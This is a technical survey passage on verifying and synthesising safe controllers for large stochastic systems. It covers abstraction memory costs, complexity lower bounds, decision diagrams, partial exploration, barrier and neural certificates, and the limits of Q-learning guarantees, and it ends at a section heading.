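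| System | Variables | Actions | Cells | Memory | Time | Guaranteed probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 2 | 192,000 | 0.6 GB | 13 minutes | 0.004 on average | Mathiesen and colleagues |
| Linear model | 6 | no choice | 262,144 | 0.24 GB | 6 minutes | 0.958 on average | Mathiesen and colleagues |
| Linear model | 7 | no choice | 2,097,152 | 2.3 GB | 3.9 hours | 0.952 on average | Mathiesen and colleagues |
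| Building heating | 7 | 8 | 4,915,200 | 0.8 GB | 1.8 hours | below 10⁻¹⁰ | Abate and colleagues |
| Building heating | 7 | no choice | 107,163 | 92 GB | unfinished after 24 hours | none | Wooding and Lavaei |

The task in the fourth row was to keep a temperature within half a degree of its target for six steps. The tool found a policy, but the lower bound on its probability of success was practically 0 and the upper bound practically 1, so we can't tell from them whether the policy works. The cart's bounds were also far apart, with an average gap of 0.76. The two linear models have strong guarantees, but they offer no choice of action, so the tool only had to verify their behaviour.

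The number of variables alone can also be misleading. IMPaCT analysed a 14-variable system in about half an hour, but with only two values per variable, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 cells. In its seven-variable building model, five variables had only three values each.

Mathiesen and colleagues saved most of the memory by exploiting independent noise. If a separate disturbance acts on each variable, the probability of landing in a cell is a product with one factor per variable. The seven-variable linear model has eight intervals per variable, so each cell needs only about 56 pairs of bounds instead of the two million in an ordinary interval MDP, which would have needed about 70 terabytes. The product form also rules out combinations that independent noise could never produce, which tightens the bounds. But the computing time still grows with the square of the number of cells, so the seven-variable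 model took almost forty times as long to solve as the six-variable one.

The same paper measures the price of precision on a parking problem with two variables and a hundred time steps:

| Cells | Memory | Average gap between the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 36 MB | 0.0204 |
| 22,500 | 938 MB | 0.0070 |
| 360,000 | 59,499 MB | 0.0014 |

Reducing the gap by a factor of about 15 took almost 1,700 times as much memory, and this is for only two variables.

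*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) extends the product form to systems whose equations are unknown by counting observed transitions separately for each variable. With four variables and 20 intervals per variable, this requires estimating 80 probabilities for each cell and action instead of 160,000. Because there are fewer estimates, each can use a larger share of the permitted chance of error, which narrows the interval around it for the same data. On five systems with up to four variables, the method used up to 23 times less memory than the best ordinary abstraction and raised the guaranteed probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. It still requires knowing how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to the next, which the data alone can't establish.

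### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The methods so far treat time as a series of steps and check safety only at each step. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the counterpart for continuous time. The system follows a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u, d), where u is the control and d is a disturbance chosen by an opponent, as in the safety game. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe set, with a negative sign inside it. V(x, t) is then the smallest value of l that the system will reach between time t and the deadline if both sides play as well as possible. It satisfies

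∂V/∂t + min(0, max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)) = 0,

and equals l(x) at the deadline. The controller can stay safe from every state where V is positive, and the slope of V indicates which control to use.

Few such equations have closed-form solutions, so programs usually approximate V on a grid. These programs store only one number per grid point and no table of transitions, but the memory still grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it did for the drones. With 100 points per variable, six variables take 8 terabytes. The usual numerical solution converges to V only as the grid becomes finer, so a proof of safety must account for the remaining error separately.

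### A lower bound for every deterministic algorithm

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) proved in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* that, for a broad class of problems, every deterministic algorithm requires exponential computation, whether or not it uses a grid.

In their setting, the state consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, and the action of m such numbers. Each action has a cost, discounted by a factor α per step, and the aim is to minimise the expected total. The cost function and the density have bounded Lipschitz constants. The algorithm can do exact arithmetic on real numbers, but it can learn about the model only by querying the cost and the density at particular points. It must return the optimal cost from every starting state to within ε.

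In the worst case, the number of queries is at least of the order of

(1 / ((1 − α)² ε))^(2n+m).

The exponent is the number of arguments of the density p(y | x, a), which takes n numbers for the next state, n for the current state and m for the action. With six state variables and two action variables, the exponent is 14, so halving ε multiplies the number of queries by 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

The bound is lower under a mixing condition, which requires that every state can lead to some common set of states in one step, under any action, with a density above a fixed minimum. The starting state then soon stops mattering, and (1 − α)² in the formula becomes 1 − α. Both bounds are tight up to constant factors, because grid methods need no more than that order of queries.

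The proof imagines an adversary who waits to see which points the algorithm queries and then changes the model everywhere else. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, give a simple version with one state variable and no choice of action:

1. The next state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere. The cost of being in state y is y.
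2. Draw a square with the current state x on one axis and the next state y on the other, and divide it into small squares of side δ. There are 1/δ² of them.
3. Suppose the algorithm queries fewer than a quarter of the small squares. Then in at least half of the columns, at least half of the squares remain unqueried.
4. In each of these columns, the adversary raises the density slightly on the unqueried squares with low y and lowers it equally on those with high y. Each change has the shape of a pyramid of height δ/2, so the density remains within its Lipschitz limit. The total probability is still 1.
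5. The next state is now slightly more likely to be a cheap one. The expected cost of each later step falls by an amount proportional to δ, and the discounted total by an amount proportional to δ/(1 − α).

The algorithm receives the same values from both models, so it must return the same answer for both. If the true costs differ by more than 2ε, this answer is wrong for at least one of them. To rule this out, the algorithm must query about 1/((1 − α)ε)² squares, each with a side proportional to (1 − α)ε. When there is a choice of action, the adversary can also improve an action that the algorithm has hardly examined in a given state, which adds m to the exponent.

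Without mixing, a small change can have a larger effect. For example, suppose every step costs 1 in one region and 0 in another, and there is no way to leave either. The adversary then adds a small probability, proportional to δ, of moving from the first region to the second at each step. Moving avoids the cost of all remaining steps, and there are many steps at which it might happen. The total saving is therefore proportional to δ/(1 − α)², which accounts for the square in the formula.

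This result bounds the information an algorithm needs rather than the time it takes to process it, so it doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ PSPACE. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, and neither does accepting a small average error across states instead of requiring a small error in every state.

Some continuous problems remain tractable despite the theorem. It describes how the number of queries grows but not how large it is, since the constant factors depend on n and m. It covers the worst case among all models with a given Lipschitz constant, and Chow and Tsitsiklis expect a lower exponent for smoother models. An algorithm given the model's formula also has more information than one that can only query values. For example, if the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, algebraic methods find the optimal policy in polynomial time.

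The bound also applies to computing the optimal cost rather than finding a policy that achieves it. The 1989 paper contained a short argument extending it to nearly optimal policies. In *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"* (2007), Chow and Tsitsiklis withdrew this argument as insufficient, though they still thought the claim was most likely true. In principle, then, a good policy might be easier to find than an accurate estimate of the optimal cost. Synthesis would still be difficult, because it has to produce a guarantee as well as a policy. The lower bound still holds, with exponent 2n, when there is no choice of action, so even evaluating one fixed policy can take exponentially many queries.

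### How far the bound applies to safety

One version of the theorem uses a cost that is close to a crash probability, although it is still discounted. In this version, the process can stop at any step, with a probability that depends on the state and action, and there are no costs after it stops. In the proof, every step before stopping costs 1, so the expected total discounted cost is the sum over all steps t of α^t times the probability that the process is still running at step t.

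Multiplying this total by 1 − α gives the probability of surviving a mission of random length, which ends after each step with probability 1 − α. If stopping means crashing, this is a safety probability. Let N = 1/(1 − α), which is roughly the average length of the mission. An error of ε in the cost corresponds to an error of e = ε/N in the probability, so the lower bound becomes

(N / e)^(2n)

for a system without a choice of action, provided that e is small compared with 1/N. For six variables, halving the error multiplies the queries by 4,096, exactly as it multiplied the number of pairs of cells in the grid. Mission length and precision also enter in the same way as in the standard error bound, where the cell width has to be proportional to the permitted error divided by the number of steps. For this class of problems, then, an ordinary grid is about as good as any deterministic method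 that relies on queries.

With a choice of action, the correspondence is less complete. The controller in the theorem minimises cost, which means stopping the process as soon as possible. This fits a requirement to reach a goal, where stopping means arriving, and the exponent is then 2n + m. Extending the result to a controller that keeps the process running would require a mirrored version of the proof, which Chow and Tsitsiklis don't give. Their theorem also doesn't cover fixed deadlines or unlimited horizons, although the bound grows without limit as the mission gets longer.

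### Randomised algorithms

The adversary relies on knowing which points a deterministic algorithm will check, so an algorithm that picks its points at random is harder to mislead. For example, to estimate the average of a function, a deterministic method needs exponentially many points in the worst case as the number of variables grows, while the average over N random points has a typical error proportional to 1/√N for any number of variables.

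Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, applied this idea to MDPs with continuous states and a finite set of actions. His algorithm draws N states at random and runs value iteration only on them. To update a state, it computes a weighted average of the values at the sampled states for each action, with weights based on the density p, and picks the best action. The same formula gives a value for any other state, so the algorithm doesn't need to interpolate between samples. Interpolating a general function of many variables requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables, even with random sampling.

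The expected error of each update is at most a constant times n/√N. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many samples and 16 times as much work per round, because each round uses every pair of sampled states. These factors don't depend on the number of variables. But Rust, Traub and Woźniakowski (2002) point out in *Is There a Curse of Dimensionality for Contraction Fixed Points* that a deterministic algorithm still needs on the order of ε^(−2n) queries when the list of actions is finite.

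For safety, the main drawback of Rust's theorem is that it bounds only the expected error, so an unlucky sample may give a badly wrong answer. The bound does imply a guarantee with a confidence level. For example, if the expected error is 0.001, the error exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 1%. This guarantee resembles the PAC guarantees for intervals estimated from data.

The constant in the bound can also grow exponentially with the number of variables, because it includes the Lipschitz constant of the density. In the Gaussian example, that constant rose from 137 for two variables to 60,000 for six. Samples spread evenly over the space seldom land where the next state is likely to be. If this region covers 40% of the range of each variable, it contains 16% of the samples for two variables, 0.4% for six and about one in a hundred million for twenty. The method is therefore most useful when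 the distribution of the next state is widely spread out.

Random sampling can't help with continuous actions in general, because even a problem with a single decision is a search for the best point of an arbitrary function. If that point sits on a narrow peak in a space with many dimensions, random guesses are no more likely to find it than a grid.

### Special structure

Rust, Traub and Woźniakowski instead restricted the class of problems. They were motivated by economic models, which can be very large. A model of a steel wholesaler with 2,000 products, each with a price and a stock level, has 4,000 continuous variables.

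They considered problems in which some variables matter much less than others. Each variable has a weight that limits how strongly the rewards can depend on it, and the sum of the weights must remain finite however many variables there are. Under further conditions on the transition density, a deterministic algorithm can find the value at a given state to within ε using at most C/ε^p evaluations, where C and p don't depend on the number of variables. In an example about pricing a share, p can be almost 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many evaluations. This is faster than random sampling, and the guarantee holds in the worst case.

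Safety problems often lack this structure. A drone's position, speed and heading all strongly affect whether it will crash, so none of them can have a negligible weight. The theorem also requires smooth rewards, but a function that marks unsafe states jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of an obstacle.

Independence between parts of a system is more common in engineering. One example is the product form that Mathiesen and colleagues use for noise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a stronger kind of independence in *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*. Their agents share a task but move independently, so the algorithm can store the value function in compressed form.

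## Methods that avoid listing every state

The hardness results for large models concern the worst case, and most models that engineers write have more structure. They may contain many copies of one component, parts that barely affect each other, or huge regions that the system almost never enters. An algorithm can sometimes handle a model with 10³⁰ states, but only if the model has the kind of structure that the algorithm exploits.

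An engineer who knows the initial state can often drop variables from the model before solving it. Boutilier, Brafman and Geib (1998), in *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a factory that assembles one part from two others. If the factory starts without the material for those two, none of the three parts can ever change status, so the model doesn't need their variables. The algorithm finds such cases from the factored description alone, by working out which values each round of actions could produce. It can also look for pairs or larger combinations of values that never occur together, which excludes more states but takes longer.

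### Decision diagrams and abstraction

A decision diagram stores a function of many variables as a graph. Each node tests one variable, and each branch leads to another test or to the function's value. The diagram stores identical parts of the graph only once. Suppose a system has 100 components, each either working or broken, and is unsafe if any of them is broken. It has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, but the diagram for the unsafe states needs only 100 tests. If component 1 is broken, the state is unsafe. Otherwise the next test is component 2, and so on.

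Programs can add, multiply and compare diagrams without listing the individual states, so the algorithms for safety games and value iteration can process very large sets of states at once, with the same guarantee as for an explicit list. Baier and colleagues report that this takes seconds for certain classes of systems with up to 10³⁰ states.

A diagram's size can depend heavily on the order of its tests. For example, a diagram that checks whether two 20-bit numbers are equal needs about 60 nodes if its tests alternate between the numbers. If it tests every bit of one number before the other, it needs more than a million nodes, because it needs a separate node for each possible value of the first number. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) names the fixed order of tests as a drawback, along with the need to break numerical variables into bits.

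Probabilities can also make diagrams inefficient. If 20 components each affect the crash probability differently, value iteration may produce 2²⁰ different numbers, leaving the diagram no repeated values to share. Hybrid tools therefore keep the transitions in a diagram and the values in an ordinary array. In the tests that Baier and colleagues describe, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per model, explicit lists worked for up to 130 million states. The hybrid method solved a model with 2 billion states in 26 minutes, but its array still needs one number per state, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of states.

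Abstraction reduces the number of states by grouping those that differ only in detail. A second player chooses which state in the group the system is in. If this player helps the agent, the result is an upper bound on the probability of success, and if it opposes the agent, the result is a lower bound. If the bounds are far apart, the tool splits the groups and computes the bounds again. Researchers used a related abstraction, made by hand, to reduce a queueing model from 10²⁷⁸ states to 1.2 million and still obtained probabilities accurate to six decimal places.

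### Identical and independent parts

If the five drones on the 10-by-10 grid are interchangeable, we only need to track how many are in each cell. This reduces the number of joint states from 10¹⁰ to 92 million. For k drones, this reduces the number of states by at most a factor of k!, so ten drones still have 4 × 10¹³ states.

More generally, a tool can merge states that behave alike for the purposes of the specification. If it does this for each component before combining them, it may never need to build the full model. Baier and colleagues mention a model with 1.6 billion states and 7 billion transitions that shrinks to a very small one. Merging reduced some of their benchmark models by a factor of 10,000 but ran out of time or memory on others.

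A program can avoid listing far more states when the parts of a system are independent. If each of twenty robots must stay in its own corridor and steers only by its own position, the probability that all of them succeed is the product of their individual probabilities, so the program never needs a table of their joint states.

Wang and colleagues extend this idea to tasks that an automaton tracks. The probability of success is then a sum over the sequences of automaton steps that complete the task. Each sequence contributes one product, with a factor for each agent. For twenty agents, an ordinary value table would take 2.4 × 10⁴¹ bytes. The experiments, which ran on a laptop, never had more than 476 products of about 16 kilobytes each, so the products fit in 8 megabytes.

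The method subtracts an allowance for the error of each agent's grid to give a lower bound on the probability of success in the original continuous system. In the twenty-agent example, the allowance is 0.0717 per agent, which combines to 1 − 0.9283²⁰, or about 0.77, at every step. The guaranteed probability that all agents stay in bounds is therefore at most 0.23 after a single step. Finer grids improve the bound considerably, and they are practical because memory grows with the sum of the grid sizes. In a delivery task with four robots and eight state variables, each variable had 1,200 cells and an allowance of 0.0004. The guaranteed probability of finishing within 20 steps was 0.616 from one starting arrangement and 0.162 from another.

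The drawback is that each robot acts only on its own position and the automaton's state, so it can't swerve when another robot comes close. The method improves the policies by a heuristic, so it may miss a better policy, but its lower bound is valid for the policy it returns. The experiments cover only linear systems.

### Exploring only the states that matter

Suppose that each move from Wide also had a probability of 10⁻⁹ of taking the agent into a district with a billion states. An agent on the long route makes about 1.92 moves from Wide on average, so the probability that it enters the district is less than 2 × 10⁻⁹. A solver can leave the district unexplored and compute a lower bound on the probability of success by assuming that every run entering the district fails, and an upper bound by assuming that every such run succeeds. The two bounds differ by less than 2 × 10⁻⁹.

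Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, turned this idea into a general method. It gives each action in each state a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, and then repeats three steps:

1. Simulate a run from the initial state, always taking the action with the highest upper bound.
2. Go back along the run and replace both bounds of each action taken with the average of its next states' bounds, weighted by their probabilities.
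3. Stop if the bounds at the initial state differ by less than the chosen precision.

In the example, one visit to Narrow lowers the short route's upper bound to 0.9. The long route's upper bound never falls below 25/26, so the simulation never takes the short route again. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) compares this rule to "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a principle from reinforcement learning. Chance affects only which states the method visits, and the bounds are always valid because each update uses the model's exact probabilities. The method also looks for end components in the simulated runs and merges them, since waiting at Start would otherwise keep the upper bound at 1. Brázdil and colleagues proved that the method terminates with probability 1 on every finite MDP.

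On a Mars rover model with 26.6 million states, the method took 2.4 seconds, compared with 251 seconds for PRISM's fastest engine. Across the benchmarks, it visited about a thousandth of the states on average. Baier and colleagues cite a mutual exclusion protocol with 10¹³ states, on which the method visited fewer than 2,000 and still achieved a precision of 10⁻⁶.

Rare events can slow the method down, which matters for safety because crashes are usually rare. If the simulation draws next states according to their probabilities, it seldom reaches states that follow an unlikely failure. On the rover model, changing one parameter from 0.9999 to 0.0001 raised this version's running time from 11 to 67 seconds. A version that always moves to the next state with the widest gap between its bounds took less than 3 seconds in both cases. No rule for choosing the next state helps if good policies spread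 their runs evenly over billions of states, because the method then has to explore most of them.

Later work combines partial exploration with other methods. *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) groups states during the exploration, so it can stop before building the whole abstract model. *Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) extends partial exploration to games with both chance and an opponent. For systems without probabilities, *Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (Ubukata, Mu and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on small instances to choose which transition to examine next. The network outperformed earlier learned search rules in four of five problem domains. A bad choice slows the search but cannot make the resulting controller unsafe, because the synthesis algorithm still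 determines which states are winning.

### Planning by sampling from the current state

An agent with a simulator can plan from its current state without a list of transitions. In the sparse sampling algorithm of Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng, the agent draws C random next states for each of its A actions. It repeats this from each sampled state until the tree is H steps deep. It then works back from the leaves, averaging over samples and maximising over actions, to find the best first action. It takes that action and plans again from the next state.

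The tree has about (AC)^H leaves, however many states there are, even infinitely many. Kearns and colleagues proved that, for discounted rewards, a suitable C and H bring the policy's value within any chosen distance of the best. But the tree grows exponentially with the horizon H. With two actions and ten samples per action, it has 3.2 million leaves at a depth of five steps and 10¹³ at ten. They also proved that no algorithm limited to a simulator can avoid exponential growth. If the only reward lies at the end of one particular sequence of H left and right turns, finding it may take about 2^H attempts.

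Useful safety guarantees need far more than ten samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one crash probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 samples. With that many samples for each of two actions at every node, a tree two steps deep would have 2.8 billion leaves. Practical planners such as Monte Carlo tree search therefore concentrate their samples on promising branches and lose the guarantee.

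Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, recover a guarantee by using such a planner only to suggest actions. Their method is for agents that see only part of the state. It turns the suggestions into a finite-memory policy, and the model checker Storm tests whether this policy meets the safety limit. If the policy fails, the method looks for a point where it departs from the planner's suggestions, corrects it there and tries again. Poor suggestions can prevent the method from finding a policy, but cannot lead it to accept an unsafe one.

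### Policies learned from small instances

Many huge models are enlarged versions of small ones, such as a protocol with 34 participants instead of three. *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) solves one or more small instances and records the best action in each state the optimal policy can reach. It then fits a decision tree to these records. The tree chooses actions using tests such as "x > 0", which also apply to larger instances.

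In one example, an agent must pass through a chain of k identical blocks. From the smallest instance, the method learns a decision tree with a single test, which checks whether the agent is at the entrance to a block. If it is, the agent goes in; otherwise, it leaves for the next block. This policy is optimal for every k, including 10¹⁵, where even storing a table of actions would be impractical.

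Fitting a tree usually took less than 5 seconds, and the policies were nearly optimal in 13 of 21 benchmark cases. The others were sometimes very poor:

| Model | Aim | Best possible | Learned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers, 21 participants | maximise | 1 | 1 |
| Dining philosophers, 34 participants | maximise | Storm found no answer within an hour | 1 |
| Pac-Man crashing within 25 steps | minimise | 0.55 | 0.87 |
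| Pac-Man crashing within 200 steps | minimise | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| All of 5 network stations sending without a collision | maximise | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Mars rover with one probability raised to 0.89 | maximise | 0.67 | 0.20 |

An agent that can survive a short game of Pac-Man can't necessarily survive a longer one. In the network model, the tree doesn't take into account any station that was missing from the small instances. In the rover model, only the probabilities change, and the tree can't account for them because it tests only the state.

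Results from the small instances therefore guarantee nothing about the large one, so an engineer has to recompute the policy's crash probability there. With the policy fixed, the large instance is a Markov chain, which is easier to analyse than an MDP. If the chain is still too large to analyse, simulation can give a statistical bound. This is practical for moderate limits on the crash probability, but showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a crash. Neither method shows how much better another policy might be.

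Each action must also mean the same thing in both instances. Azeem and colleagues give each action a unique name because, if a tool only numbers the actions, action 3 can mean "the first philosopher eats" in a group of three but "the fourth philosopher thinks" in a larger group.

Kinská and colleagues use decision trees to simplify policies for models that Storm can already solve. For a robot crossing a small grid, an exact tree had 33 nodes. Leaving out states that the optimal policy never visits reduced it to 21, and accepting a loss of 0.001 in the probability of success reduced it to five. Their tool checks each finished tree against the model before returning it, because omitting a single crucial case could make the policy unsafe.

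### Certificates

A certificate can prove a limit on a policy's crash probability without anyone computing that probability. Once the policy is fixed, only chance affects the next state. A certificate is then a function B that assigns a number to every state and satisfies four conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ β for every possible starting state.
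- From every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next state is at most B(x).

Together they imply that the probability of the system ever becoming unsafe is at most β. If we stop each run as soon as it becomes unsafe, the expected value of B is at most β at the start and never increases. At any later time, B is at least 1 on every run that has become unsafe and at least 0 on every other run, so the probability that a run has become unsafe by then is at most β.

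A process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale. Control engineers call B a barrier certificate. For a finite model, B can be a table with one number per state, like the guesses that optimistic value iteration checks. B can also be a formula that covers infinitely many states.

Suppose a robot stands x metres from a cliff edge, where x can be any real number. At each step it backs one metre away with probability 0.6 or slips one metre closer with probability 0.4. It falls if x reaches 0 or less. The function B(x) = (2/3)^x is always positive and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Its expected next value is

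0.6 · (2/3)^(x+1) + 0.4 · (2/3)^(x−1) = 0.4 · (2/3)^x + 0.6 · (2/3)^x = B(x).

A robot that starts ten metres from the edge therefore falls with probability at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017, however long it keeps moving. The same certificate works for any slip probability below 0.4, because the expected next value is even lower. If the slip probability is 0.45, the last condition fails, so this certificate gives no bound on the probability of falling.

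Some systems are bound to fail eventually, such as a robot moving along a corridor with Gaussian noise. The last condition can then be relaxed to let the expected value of B rise by up to c per step, and the probability of a crash within K steps is at most β + cK. Suppose the robot starts on the centre line, one metre from each wall. Each step halves its distance from the centre line, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. With B(x) = x², the expected next value is x²/4 + 0.01, so c = 0.01 and the bound for ten steps is 0.1. With B(x) = x⁴, c is only 0.00036 and the bound is 0.0036. The true probability is below 10⁻¹⁶.

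Both bounds are valid, but a poorly chosen formula can make a very safe policy look risky. Wang and colleagues note that finite abstractions can give more accurate probabilities than methods that work directly on the continuous system.

Reach-avoid requirements also need a proof of progress. For this, B must decrease on average by at least some fixed amount at every step until the robot reaches Goal, except where B is 1 or more. Since B can't fall below zero, every run eventually reaches Goal or enters the region where B is at least 1. The probability of entering that region first is at most β, so the robot reaches Goal safely with probability at least 1 − β.

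To find a certificate, engineers often let B be a polynomial with unknown coefficients. A solver then looks for coefficients that let it prove each inequality by writing the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients for two variables, 210 for six and 10,626 for twenty, so the problem doesn't grow exponentially with the number of variables. This approach normally requires polynomial dynamics, and searching for the policy and certificate together is much harder than searching for the certificate alone. If the search fails, the policy may still be safe, because a certificate of higher degree or another form may exist.

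### Neural certificates and the cost of checking them

A neural network can represent functions that no low-degree polynomial approximates well. To train one as a certificate, a program picks states at random and penalises the network wherever it violates one of the inequalities. It estimates the network's expected value after one step by simulating several next states. The policy can also be a neural network, trained together with the certificate. But even if the inequalities hold at every sampled state, they may fail at others.

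A separate verifier therefore has to cover the whole space. Let D(x) be the expected value of B one step after x, minus B(x), and suppose D differs between any two states by at most L times the distance between them. If D(x) ≤ −Lr at a point x, then D is at most zero everywhere within distance r of x. The verifier checks this condition on a grid of points whose neighbourhoods of radius r cover the space. If the check fails at some point, the program adds that point to the training data or refines the grid, and tries again. Once every check succeeds, the bound is as reliable as one from a certificate found by algebra, even though the training was random.

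With a grid, the work again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose each variable ranges from 0 to 1, L is 10 and the network keeps D at or below −0.1 everywhere. Then r is 0.01, so 50 points per variable are enough if distance is measured as the largest difference in any one variable. Two variables need 2,500 points, four need 6.25 million and six need about 16 billion. This still takes fewer computing resources than a finite abstraction with the same cells, because the verifier checks each point separately and stores no table of transitions. When Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues introduced this approach for reach-avoid policies in 2023, all three of their test systems had two state variables.

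Verifiers can save work by using larger neighbourhoods where D is well below zero. They can also bound the network's output over whole boxes and split only the boxes where the bound is too weak. This helps most when the network varies smoothly, but in the worst case the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Strict safety limits make the check harder. Proving that the crash probability is at most one in a million requires B to be a million times larger at the unsafe states than at the starting states. B is then very steep, so the check needs a fine grid. In 2025, Thom Badings and colleagues instead trained a network to represent the logarithm of B, which has to rise by only about 14. They verified reach-avoid requirements with probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

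### Why the worst case remains

All of these methods rely on structure that not every factored MDP has. None of them can handle every factored MDP in polynomial time, because deciding whether absolute safety is achievable is EXPTIME-complete. For example, in the game that checks a long computation entry by entry, the entries may have no repeated pattern for a decision diagram to store once. The game doesn't split into independent parts, because neighbouring entries depend on one another. An algorithm can't safely ignore most of the entries, because a mistake in a single one can decide the outcome. Solving small instances is little help either, because a longer computation can do something that no shorter one does.

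Certificates have a similar limit. If every factored MDP with an absolutely safe policy had a short certificate checkable in polynomial time, every problem in EXPTIME would belong to NP. Nobody has ruled this out, but hardly any researchers believe it.

If one method fails, a safe policy may still exist, and another method may find it. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommend their method as one of several to try on the same problem. Engineers can also design a system with the structure that a method needs. For example, keeping delivery robots in separate lanes may lengthen their routes, but it makes it much easier to prove that they are safe.

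## Why reinforcement learning scales and what it leaves unproved

Some systems have none of the structure that these methods need, and for others nobody knows the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning (RL) can often find a good policy for such systems. The agent tries actions, in the real system or in a simulator, and adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives. RL has produced strong players of backgammon, Atari games and Go, which have far too many states for value iteration. But the shortcuts that let RL handle so many states also remove most of the grounds for a guarantee.

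### Samples instead of sums

For discounted rewards, value iteration can store a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. This is the expected total reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman update is

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · max over b of Q(s′, b), summed over the next states s′,

where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the sum with one observed transition. The agent takes a in s, receives a reward r, arrives in some state s′ and updates

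Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) ].

The learning rate α determines how far a single observation moves the estimate.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching Goal, without discounting, and currently values Wide at 0.9. The Bellman update gives 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.932. With α = 0.1, Q-learning gives 0.91 if the next move reaches Goal, 0.81 if it ends in Crash and 0.9 if the agent stays in Wide. The probability-weighted average of these results is 0.9032, a tenth of the way from 0.9 to 0.932. Each sampled update is noisy, but on average it moves the value in the same direction as the Bellman update without requiring the agent to know δ.

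For the five drones on the grid, one round of value iteration takes about 10¹⁵ multiplications, whereas one Q-learning update takes a single simulated move and a search for the best of 3,125 joint actions. The agent also doesn't have to update every state. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) explains that dynamic programming works over the entire state space, while RL learns only from the agent's own experience. As the policy improves, the agent spends most of its time in states that good policies reach. Partial exploration saves work in a similar way, but it also keeps valid bounds for the states it skips.

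A table of Q would still need 3 × 10¹³ entries for the five drones, or about 250 terabytes. RL programs therefore usually replace the table with a neural network. A network with ten million parameters fits in 40 megabytes and gives a value for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. This makes RL possible even in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

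### What the convergence theorem assumes

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The learning rate must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that later observations can still correct early errors. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often.

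That last condition includes the dangerous actions. To learn that Narrow leads to a crash one time in ten, the agent has to crash there repeatedly. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a real vehicle it would defeat the purpose. (A shield can block such actions if someone has a safety model to compute it from.)

Trying every action infinitely often is also impossible in practice, so what matters is how accurate the estimates are after a finite number of samples. Suppose a simulator can start from any state. To bring all the values of a discounted problem within ε of the truth, the best algorithms need roughly

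|S| · |A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, because any pair that it hasn't sampled might be exceptionally good or bad. At a million simulated moves per second, trying every joint action of the five drones once in every state would take about a year. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the values must be accurate to within 1 out of a possible 100, the formula calls for a million samples per pair. The simulation would then take about a million years.

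State-space explosion remains a problem because the number of samples needed grows with the number of states, |S|. Sparse sampling avoids this dependence, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the horizon.

A neural network removes the need to visit every state, but the convergence theorem no longer applies. In a table, an update changes one entry, whereas in a network it changes the values of other states too. A standard example with a single parameter w shows how this can go wrong. The first state has the estimated value w and the second has 2w. The first always leads to the second, the second ends the run, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. If the program updates only on transitions from the first state, each update is

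w ← w + α · (γ · 2w − w).

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, this multiplies w by 1.098. After 100 updates the estimate is more than 10,000 times its starting value, although the agent has never received a reward. Updating equally often on transitions from the second state would bring w back to 0, so the outcome depends on which states the data come from. RL programs use various techniques to prevent such runaway estimates, and they often work well, but no general theorem guarantees that the values converge to the right answer for deep networks.

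Hasanbeig and colleagues faced the same limit when they trained agents on temporal-logic tasks. For finite models, they proved that their algorithm converges to a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula, and they computed this probability during training. For continuous models, they used neural networks and could report only that the learned policies succeeded in experiments. Without a separately checked certificate, a network's value for a state is an estimate with no known error bound.

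### When the best reward is not the safest

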